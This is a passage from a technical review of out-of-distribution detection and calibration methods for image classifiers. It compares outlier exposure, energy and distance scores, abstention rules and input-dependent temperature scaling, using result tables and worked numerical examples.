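| Generated outliers | 11.7% | 100% | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| ACET | 6.1% | 0% | 0.869 | 0.937 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 100% | 0.953 | 0.988 |
| Density-based | 5.8% | 0% | 0.942 | 0.982 |

Outlier exposure was the best method on real images but failed completely against a deliberate search. The density-based method did nearly as well on real images and can't fail inside the certified balls. But its guarantee applies only far from the training data, and unknown objects in ordinary photographs are usually much closer. Meinke and Hein conclude that the density-based method does not reduce accuracy, but its use raised the test error on CIFAR-100 from 23.3% to 25.9%.

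### Do uniform targets soften too much?

In July 2026 a paper challenged the uniform target itself. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that a picture of a school bus should remain closer to "truck" than to "cat" even if neither label is right. Uniform targets push all the logits together and erase this relation, which they call over-softening. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure, uses the network's own output at a learned temperature $T$ between 1 and 10 as the target. With $q_T = \operatorname{softmax}(z(x')/T)$, the loss is

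$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \alpha\Bigl[D\bigl(q_T, u\bigr) + D\bigl(p(x'), q_T\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term in brackets pulls the target towards uniform, and the second pulls the output towards the target.

Suppose the school bus has logits of 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, which give truck a probability of 0.936. A uniform target of 0.333 pushes the truck logit down with a strength of 0.60. At $T = 2$, the target for truck is 0.736 and the strength falls to 0.20. Whenever $T$ is above 1, the target is flatter than the output, so the output still moves towards uniform, but more slowly.

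The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. "Near" sets contain objects similar to the known classes, and "far" sets contain things such as digits and textures.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
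| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE improved on outlier exposure in every row and was slightly more accurate on familiar images. Its largest gain was 8.7 percentage points, on far images for CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet. With a wide ResNet, the corresponding gain was only 1.3 points.

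The improvement is better supported than its explanation. Wan and colleagues support the explanation with an upper bound on the difference between average confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images. But in the range they consider, shrinking the average logit gap on outliers raises this bound if the variance stays the same, which favours uniform outputs. The bound also contains a remainder of unknown size. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, even random hard labels for the outliers did better than uniform ones on the far images (51.2% accepted, against 54.8%), and preserving the relations between classes can't explain that part of the gain.

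These results also show that low confidence learned on outliers carries over unevenly to other unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-100, the outliers and part of the near test data both came from Tiny ImageNet, but from different classes. Outlier exposure helped greatly on the near images but little on the far ones. On ImageNet, where the outliers came from the 800 remaining classes, it lowered the AUROC for far images from 0.901 to 0.882. AOE recovered only part of that loss, reaching 0.892.

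### Calibration on familiar inputs

The optimum of outlier exposure gives no reason to expect better calibration on familiar data. Where outliers are rare, the best output is the true probability, as with cross-entropy, so the penalty doesn't directly correct overconfidence caused by overfitting. Where outliers overlap with familiar data, the penalty causes underconfidence. For example, if outliers make up a tenth of the weighted density at some input and the most likely class has a true probability of 0.95 there, the best output for that class with ten classes is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.865$.

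Few studies measure calibration on familiar data. Lee and colleagues found that training with generated outliers lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.185 to 0.146, while temperature scaling of the ordinary network lowered it to 0.071. Combining the two methods lowered it to 0.062. On SVHN, generated outliers alone lowered ECE only from 0.053 to 0.051. Wan and colleagues do not report calibration error.

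Hendrycks and colleagues report better calibration, but they measured it on test data that was half unfamiliar inputs. On this mixture, outlier exposure lowered ECE for CIFAR-10 from 0.126 to 0.056, using equally filled bins and temperature scaling for the networks trained with and without it. Every prediction on the unfamiliar half is wrong, so lower confidence there improves the result even if calibration on the familiar half stays the same or gets worse.

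A softmax over ten classes also can't give a confidence below 0.1, although the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rescaled the confidence $p$ to $(p - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, which lowered the ECE further, to 0.041. But this also lowers a correct confidence of 0.55 on a familiar image to 0.50.

In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) treats good calibration on familiar data and low confidence on unfamiliar data as conflicting goals. Huang's method trains a Bayesian neural network with penalties for miscalibration and for confidence on outliers, then withholds predictions on inputs where it predicts poor calibration.

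## Flagging unfamiliar inputs so that their confidence is not used

Instead of training the network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs, a system can leave it as it is and ignore its answers on them. To build such a filter, one

1. computes an OOD score for familiar inputs kept out of training;
2. picks a threshold that most of them pass, for example 95%;
3. computes the score of every later input and compares it with the threshold;
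4. gives the network's answer and confidence if the input passes, and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a person.

Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar inputs. The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% as long as the distribution of familiar inputs doesn't change, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the filter will catch remains unknown.

### Four common scores

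The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the confidence. The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low energy. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (10, 7) and (3, 0) both give a confidence of 0.953, but their energies are −10.05 and −3.05. An energy threshold of −5 would accept the first input and flag the second. The largest logit is a similar score, since its exponential usually dominates the sum used to compute the energy.

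Other scores use the network's features, meaning the activations $\phi(x)$ of its last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from the nearest class mean:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around these averages. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 from the average adds 0.25 to the distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

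Nearest-neighbour scores compare $\phi(x)$ with the features of individual training examples, for instance by measuring the distance to the 100th nearest. They require no assumptions about the shape of a class, but the system has to store the training features. The basic score of Tack and colleagues multiplies the input's cosine similarity to the nearest training example by the length of the input's feature vector, because their training method tends to give familiar images longer vectors.

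Rounding can distort even the softmax score. Logits of 20 and 0 give a confidence about two billionths below 1, which a 32-bit number rounds to 1, so all inputs with at least this gap between logits get the same score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that such rounding lowered a vision transformer's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or a higher temperature before the softmax.

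### Three tasks with different solutions

Detecting new classes, detecting wrong answers and stating correct probabilities are separate tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the best possible rules for the first two. As before, $\pi_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$, and $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If abstaining costs $c$ times as much as a wrong answer, the best rule for avoiding errors on familiar inputs is to answer when

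$$\max_k \pi_k(x) \ge 1-c$$

For detecting new classes, the best rule is to accept an input when

$$\frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{f_{\text{out}}(x)} > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of familiar inputs and both kinds of mistake cost the same.

The two rules can disagree completely. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is familiar because it lies one standard deviation from both centres, but it is equally likely to belong to either class, so an error detector should reject it. An input at 10 lies nine standard deviations from the nearer centre, so an OOD detector should reject it, even though the odds in favour of the nearer class are about 500 million to one.

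Neither kind of detection requires calibrated scores. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, one can use validation data to choose a threshold that withholds 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors. Only the order of the scores matters here. Calibration is necessary when someone reads the confidence as a probability, or when the threshold comes directly from costs, as in the first rule above.

### An example with rare unknown classes

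Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to classes the network was not trained on. A detector flags 80 of these and 5% of the other 9,900. The network classifies 90% of those 9,900 correctly, and the detector flags the correctly and incorrectly classified ones at the same rate.

| Inputs | Number | Flagged | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown classes | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Known classes | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 | about 940 |
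| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 | about 960 |

Only 14% of the flags are right (80 of 575), because familiar inputs are much more common. If 1,000 of the inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 1,250 flags and 64% of them would be right. A user therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right from the detector's AUROC alone.

About 940 of the 960 remaining errors are on familiar inputs. The detector lowers the error rate among answered inputs from 10.9% to 10.2%, and even a perfect detector would leave it at 10%. Real detectors may do a little better than this, because standard OOD detectors also tend to reject misclassified familiar inputs (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*).

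Abstaining when confidence is low can prevent many more of these errors. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier for the spectra of short-lived astronomical events. Withholding its least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy from 0.866 to 0.912. On a test set of 3,396 spectra, about 190 of the 340 withheld predictions were therefore wrong. If the same share were wrong in the example above, withholding 575 predictions would prevent about 320 errors, compared with 130 for the OOD detector.

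The astronomers' system also has a separate anomaly detector. Of the spectra whose predictions they withheld, 67 to 81% scored below the detector's alarm threshold, depending on how many predictions they withheld. Most of the doubtful spectra were therefore ordinary ones, largely from known classes that are hard to tell apart.

### Methods that make errors harder to detect

Calibration methods other than label smoothing can also make errors harder to find. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained several networks with popular calibration methods, three times each, and used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Mixup lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 but also lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss reduced ECE to 0.016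 and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907.

Temperature scaling had little effect, as expected, because it mostly preserves the order of predictions. In the later tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, a temperature fitted on validation data lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.850 to 0.847 on CIFAR-100. Even the best temperature for the test data raised the AUROC by only about 0.001.

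Zhu, Cheng and colleagues attribute the harm to lower confidence on correct predictions. The drop in AUROC is much better evidence for this than the rise they found in ECE computed on correct predictions alone. The accuracy of correct predictions is always 1, so their ECE rises whenever their confidence falls, even when the lower confidence is appropriate.

The 2024 study extended the comparison to OOD methods. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. The results in the first three rows come from the same trained network and differ only in the score used.

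| Method | CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.849 | 0.885 |
| Largest logit | 0.850 | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Energy | 0.847 | 0.905 | 0.768 | 0.851 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax score | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.864 |

Energy does worse because it measures the size of the logits, while doubt between classes depends on the gap between them. Logits of (10, 9.5) give a confidence of 0.62 and an energy of −10.5, while logits of (5, 0) give 0.993 and −5.0. Lower energy counts as safer, so the more doubtful prediction is ranked as the safer one.

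Both studies propose training methods that seek flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Zhu and colleagues reason that such changes should not alter a correct prediction with a wide margin, and they report that this approach improves error detection and calibration.

### A benchmark with many kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues argue that studies of error detection and OOD detection each test too few kinds of failure. They also warn that AUROC can mislead when methods change the network, because each network then makes different errors. A method that adds easily detected errors can improve its AUROC while making the system worse.

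They instead use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so it depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose a network answers four inputs, and its third most confident answer is wrong. As coverage grows from one input to four, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.146. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the average would be 0.063.

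The benchmark uses six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue scans, and two types of network. It tests familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified familiar images, so those results measure only how well correct answers are separated from unfamiliar inputs. The table shows AURC in per cent for a vision transformer, and lower values are better.

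| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers as new classes | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Wildlife, familiar | 8.6 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
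| Wildlife with new classes | 26.7 | 27.1 | 36.0 |

The numbers for new classes are high because every answer on them counts as an error. The softmax score was the best of the three on all familiar, corrupted and new-subtype images in the table. OOD scores helped on some of the new classes, but Mahalanobis distance did much worse than softmax on the wildlife images, even when the animals were new.

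Across the whole benchmark, no published method beat the softmax baselines on a realistic range of failures. One of these baselines averages the softmax over Monte Carlo dropout samples. The OOD scores did best mainly on new classes from a very different setting, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on objects. These results show that a score that is good at OOD detection isn't automatically good at detecting a wider range of failures. They don't show that no score can do both, because the benchmark predates many newer scores.

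### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Its features can show whether an input produces unusual activations, and its logits can show uncertainty between cars and trucks, but neither directly shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

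In one experiment, an 18-layer ResNet trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs, which it had not seen in training, overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Logit scores have the opposite problem when familiar images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. When Li, Lu and colleagues used logit scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

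Choosing better features would help, but the best choice depends on the unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The same directions often worsened detection of other unfamiliar sets.

They also tested several proposed solutions:

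- Combining feature and logit scores helped for some models and datasets but not consistently.
- Larger models learned more useful features, but even a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data had an error of over 5% that the authors attribute to overlapping features.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles rely on disagreement that shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs are still just as possible. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

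Modelling the density of familiar inputs is not a complete solution either, because the best rule needs the ratio of the familiar and unfamiliar densities. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, because −2 and 2 get the same score. Flagging larger values gives 0.921. A density model centred far below 0 would also rank larger values as more unusual, even though it would describe the familiar data very badly.

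The argument shows that no detector built from familiar data alone can be reliable for every kind of unfamiliar input. A detector may still be useful in a particular application, where one may know roughly what to expect. The estimate of unavoidable error may also be too high, because Li, Lu and colleagues obtained it by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, and a curved boundary might separate them better.

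### Joint rules for unfamiliar and doubtful inputs

One reply is to treat the two reasons for abstaining together. Narasimhan and colleagues assign a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ to rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ to answering an unfamiliar one, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ to a wrong answer on a familiar one. Comparing the expected costs of answering and abstaining at each input shows that the system should abstain when

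$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Bigl(1-\max_k \pi_k(x)\Bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{f_{\text{out}}(x)}{f_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term is the risk of a wrong answer, and the second is the risk that the input is unfamiliar. The rule covers only errors when $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ and only new classes when $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$. The next table uses $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, so the system abstains when the two terms add up to more than 0.1.

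| Highest class probability | Density ratio $f_{\text{out}}/f_{\text{in}}$ | Error term | Unfamiliarity term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.055 | answer |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.160 | abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.135 | abstain |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.110 | abstain |

In the last row, neither term alone would be enough to withhold the answer.

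Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that a threshold on the softmax alone can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one input has true probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.10 for an unknown class, and another has 0.08, 0.01 and 0.91. An ideal network trained only on cats and dogs would give both inputs a confidence of 0.889, which is the cat probability divided by the total for cats and dogs, so no softmax threshold could separate them.

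The main practical difficulty is estimating the density ratio, since the density of unfamiliar inputs is unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two solutions. With only familiar data, one can combine an existing confidence score with an existing OOD score, but the result then depends on how well the OOD score approximates the ratio. With a sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, one can train a model to estimate both terms.

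Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two separate thresholds instead of a sum. The system answers only if the input passes an OOD test and the prediction passes a confidence test. They measure the result with an F1 score, which in this setting equals

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers}}{\text{all answers} + \text{all familiar inputs}}$$

and search for the pair of thresholds that maximizes it. On a standard OOD benchmark, adding an OOD score helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. This agrees with the pattern that Jaeger and colleagues found.

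The two-threshold approach can't score worse than either test alone, because setting one test's threshold low enough turns that test off and leaves only the other. Li, Sha and colleagues also choose the thresholds on the evaluation data, including the unfamiliar inputs, so the scores show what is possible rather than what a user would achieve. False alarms also lower $F_1$ heavily. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the detector lowers $F_1$ from 0.895 to 0.876, because it withholds about 445 correct answers to prevent 130 wrong ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a withheld correct one, which $F_1$ doesn't measure.

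Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use a single score to detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. They compress the activations of several layers, group them into clusters and link the clusters to classes. The score measures how closely the resulting pattern across layers resembles the usual pattern for the predicted class. They report better results than earlier methods on both tasks, but they tested only two network architectures.

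Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, keep the softmax score and add only the feature information that it lacks. Their October 2026 method removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measures the distance of what remains to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class. It then converts the confidence and the distance into percentiles $s_m$ and $s_r$ among correctly classified validation images, with higher values for more typical ones, and combines them:

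$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

With $w = 0.8$, a prediction with percentiles of 0.5 for confidence and 0.01 for features scores −1.48, while one with percentiles of 0.3 and 0.5 scores −1.10. The first prediction is more confident but ranks lower because its features are very unusual for its class.

Their experiments also help explain why feature distances often do worse than softmax at finding errors. When they used a distance score alone, comparing an input with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with softmax, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax already contains most of the information about how well the classes separate.

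The combined score matched or beat softmax by AUROC in 379 of 385 comparisons and trailed it by at most 0.0002 in the rest. The gains were larger for networks whose softmax ranked errors poorly. For two versions of the same vision transformer, they were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. These tests used corrupted or unusual images of known classes, so they measured detection of wrong answers, not of new classes.

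## Lowering confidence according to how unfamiliar an input is

A filter either passes on a network's confidence unchanged or withholds the prediction. An OOD score can instead determine how far to lower the confidence, usually through a temperature that depends on the input $x$:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T(x)}}$$

All logits of an input share the same positive $T(x)$, so the predicted class doesn't change.

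### One temperature fitted with unrelated images

The simplest variant doesn't compute an OOD score at all. It keeps a single temperature and changes the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues

1. add images that have nothing to do with the task, about one for every ten in the calibration set;
2. give each of these images a target of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes;
3. fit one temperature to the combined set by minimizing cross-entropy.

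They used photographs of textures, even for networks that read medical scans.

Every unrelated image pushes the temperature up. With $\beta = 1/T$, the slope of its loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_k z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

The first term is an average of the logits that gives more weight to the larger ones, so it exceeds the plain average unless all logits are equal. The slope is therefore positive, so a smaller $\beta$ lowers the loss. Since the total loss is convex in $\beta$, adding such images always raises the best temperature.

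The new temperature applies to familiar inputs too. In the earlier example, a two-class network always had a logit gap of 4 and was right 88% of the time, which gave $T = 2.01$. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 such cases, and 100 unrelated images with the same gap are added. The average target for the predicted class falls to $(880 + 50)/1100 = 0.845$, and the temperature rises to 2.35. Familiar inputs now get a confidence of 0.845, which is 0.035 too low. If corrupted inputs have the same gap but an accuracy of 80%, their confidence is now 0.045 too high, down from 0.08. Unrelated images also get 0.845, although every prediction on them is wrong.

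Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. The added images improved calibration on shifted data but sometimes made it substantially worse on familiar data. A temperature that depends on the input can in principle avoid this problem by staying at 2.01 for familiar inputs and rising only for unfamiliar ones.

### Density-aware calibration

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, let the temperature grow with the distance to the training data. Their method, density-aware calibration, needs the training images, a calibration set of familiar images and access to the network's hidden layers. To fit it, one

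1. runs the training images through the network and stores their normalized feature vectors from several layers, typically the last layer of each block;
2. measures, for each calibration image and each layer $l$, the distance $s_l$ to the $k$-th nearest stored vector;
3. fits the weights $w_l$ in the formula below by minimizing the squared error between the probabilities and the labels;
4. fits an ordinary post-hoc correction, such as temperature scaling, to the rescaled logits.

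$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

For a new input, the system measures the distances, divides the logits by $T(x)$ and applies the second correction. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would raise the confidence of outliers. $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet, for which only 1% of the training images were stored.

Suppose the fit gives $w_0 = 0.5$ and weights of 1 and 2 for two layers, and an input has logits of 4, 1 and 0. If its distances are 0.3 and 0.4, the temperature is 1.6 and the confidence is 0.81. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.9, the temperature is 2.9 and the confidence is 0.62.

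The method learns the weights only from differences among familiar images, where the classifier tends to be wrong more often on images far from their neighbours. It assumes that this relation also holds for unfamiliar images.

It also differs from the earlier post-hoc maps by using information from the hidden layers, so the proof that a map of the outputs can't lower refinement error doesn't apply to it. Tomani and colleagues found that the fitted weights concentrated on a few layers, which never included the logits. Giving the method access to every layer didn't necessarily improve calibration, which they attribute to overfitting.

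The table compares temperature scaling with and without density-aware calibration. The averages cover clean images and images with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at each of five levels of severity.

| Data and network | Average ECE, without | Average ECE, with | Change in ECE, clean images | Change in ECE, heaviest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 0.050 | 0.045 | −0.004 | −0.011 |
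| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.115 | 0.065 | −0.002 | −0.081 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 0.066 | 0.048 | +0.001 | −0.032 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 0.072 | 0.044 | +0.005 | −0.064 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.042 | 0.038 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

Calibration on clean images worsened little or not at all, which is the expected advantage of an input-dependent temperature. Across 12 networks and five post-hoc corrections, adding density-aware calibration lowered average ECE in 59 of 60 cases, but the size of the gain varied a lot. With temperature scaling, two networks improved by only 0.0002 to 0.0003. The vision transformer's average ECE was already 0.038 without any correction. Temperature scaling raised it, and density-aware calibration only reversed that increase.

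Tomani and colleagues measured how well confidence separated ordinary ImageNet images from images of 200 object classes that ImageNet lacks. When used with temperature scaling on DenseNet169, the method raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.855, a much smaller effect than on corrupted images.

### Energy-based scaling

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use only the logits, through the energy score $E(x)$. Their method needs a familiar calibration set and some unrelated images. It

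1. fits an ordinary temperature $T_0$ to the familiar calibration set;
2. computes the energy of every familiar and unrelated image;
3. fits one bell curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, to the energies of correct predictions and another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, to those of wrong predictions, counting all unrelated images as wrong;
4. chooses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimize the squared error between probabilities and labels.

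The temperature of an input is then

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(E(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(E(x))$$

Unrelated images have no correct label, so the version that Roschewitz and colleagues describe sets the target for these images to zero for every class. The squared error is then $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is lowest for a uniform prediction. At test time the method needs only the logits, the two curves and three numbers.

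Suppose the energies of correct predictions average −10 and those of wrong ones average −3, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the fit gives $T_0 = 1.5$, $\theta_1 = 2$ and $\theta_2 = 5$. The three inputs below all have a softmax confidence of 0.953 before the correction.

| Logits | Energy | Temperature | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | −10.05 | 1.10 | 0.938 |
| 3, 0 | −3.05 | 2.50 | 0.769 |
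| 20, 17 | −20.05 | 1.50 | 0.881 |

As the last row shows, an energy far from both curves leaves the temperature at $T_0$, however unusual the input is. Energy-based scaling therefore can't prevent the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ReLU networks far from the data. Density-aware calibration can't either, because distances between normalized vectors have an upper limit, which also limits its temperature.

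Kim and Kwon used 100 unrelated images for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 for ImageNet. The table gives average ECE over clean images and five levels of corruption.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Energy-based, no unrelated images | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet201 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet201 | 0.228 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
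| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet201 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the energy score helped even without unrelated images. On ImageNet, it improved on temperature scaling only when unrelated images were included, so the gain there may come more from the extra images than from the energy score. Kim and Kwon didn't test temperature scaling with the same images, but Roschewitz and colleagues later made that comparison. The kind of unrelated image made little difference, with house numbers and textures giving almost the same ECE.

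For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the method outperformed the uncorrected network on both clean and corrupted images. It also helped with larger changes of style, such as sketches of the ImageNet classes, where energy-based scaling lowered DenseNet201's ECE from 0.281 to 0.171, compared with 0.256 for temperature scaling. An ECE of 0.171 is still far too high to read the confidence as a probability.

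On texture photographs, which belong to none of the classes the network was trained on, energy-based scaling gave the lowest average confidence of the methods tested. But it separated these photographs from familiar images little better than temperature scaling did, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.748 for a CIFAR-100 network. If energy-based scaling had raised the temperature mainly for the textures, the AUROC should have risen more.

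Combining the two methods isn't reliably better. When Kim and Kwon added density-aware calibration to their own method, ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.119 to 0.090, but it rose from 0.060 to 0.078 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.050 to 0.057 on ImageNet.

### An auxiliary class for wrong predictions

Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, had earlier proposed a different approach. A small neural network takes the classifier's $K$ logits and outputs $K+1$ probabilities $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{K+1}$. The extra class means "the classifier got this wrong", not "this input is unfamiliar". In the calibration data, each correctly classified input keeps its label and each misclassified one gets label $K+1$. With $w_k = 1$ for the assigned label and 0 otherwise, the small network minimizes

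$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \ln \mu_k - \lambda_1 (1-w_{K+1})\ln(1-\mu_{K+1}) - \lambda_2 w_{K+1}\ln \mu_{K+1}$$

The second term keeps correct predictions out of the extra class, and $\lambda_2$ sets how much the wrong ones count. At test time the classifier's predicted class $\hat y$ stands, and its confidence is one of two combinations:

$$1-\sqrt{(1-\mu_{\hat y})\,\mu_{K+1}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\mu_{\hat y}\,(1-\mu_{K+1})}$$

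A validation set is used to choose between the two formulas. For $\mu_{\hat y} = 0.7$ and $\mu_{K+1} = 0.2$, they give confidences of 0.755 and 0.748. Unlike temperature scaling, the second formula can lower the confidence below $1/K$, which is useful for inputs from unknown classes.

The method needs labelled data from the new conditions, so it can't calibrate a network for a shift that nobody has seen yet. Shao and colleagues used 30,000 labelled images from each changed dataset, plus 2,000 for choosing settings. They also fitted a simplified model to one changed dataset and adapted it to another with only 520 labelled images. The table gives ECE for a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling also used the 30,000 images.

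| Test images | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Auxiliary class | Adapted with 520 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly rotated and shifted | 80% | 0.139 | 0.046 | 0.014 | – |
| Strongly rotated and shifted | 62% | 0.282 | 0.092 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| 30% from CIFAR-100 | 71% | 0.243 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Half altered to cause errors | 47% | 0.489 | 0.341 | 0.035 | 0.038 |

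The third row is less impressive than it looks, because the auxiliary class may have learned to recognize images on which the network had trained. The familiar images, 70% of the total, came from CIFAR-10's training set, and the overall accuracy of 71% suggests that the network got nearly all of them right and nearly all the CIFAR-100 images wrong. Shao and colleagues don't report results on clean test images. On rotated and shifted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling of a 50-layer ResNet gave a lower ECE than the auxiliary class did (0.016 against 0.033 for the mild changes).

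### Novelty is not the same as error

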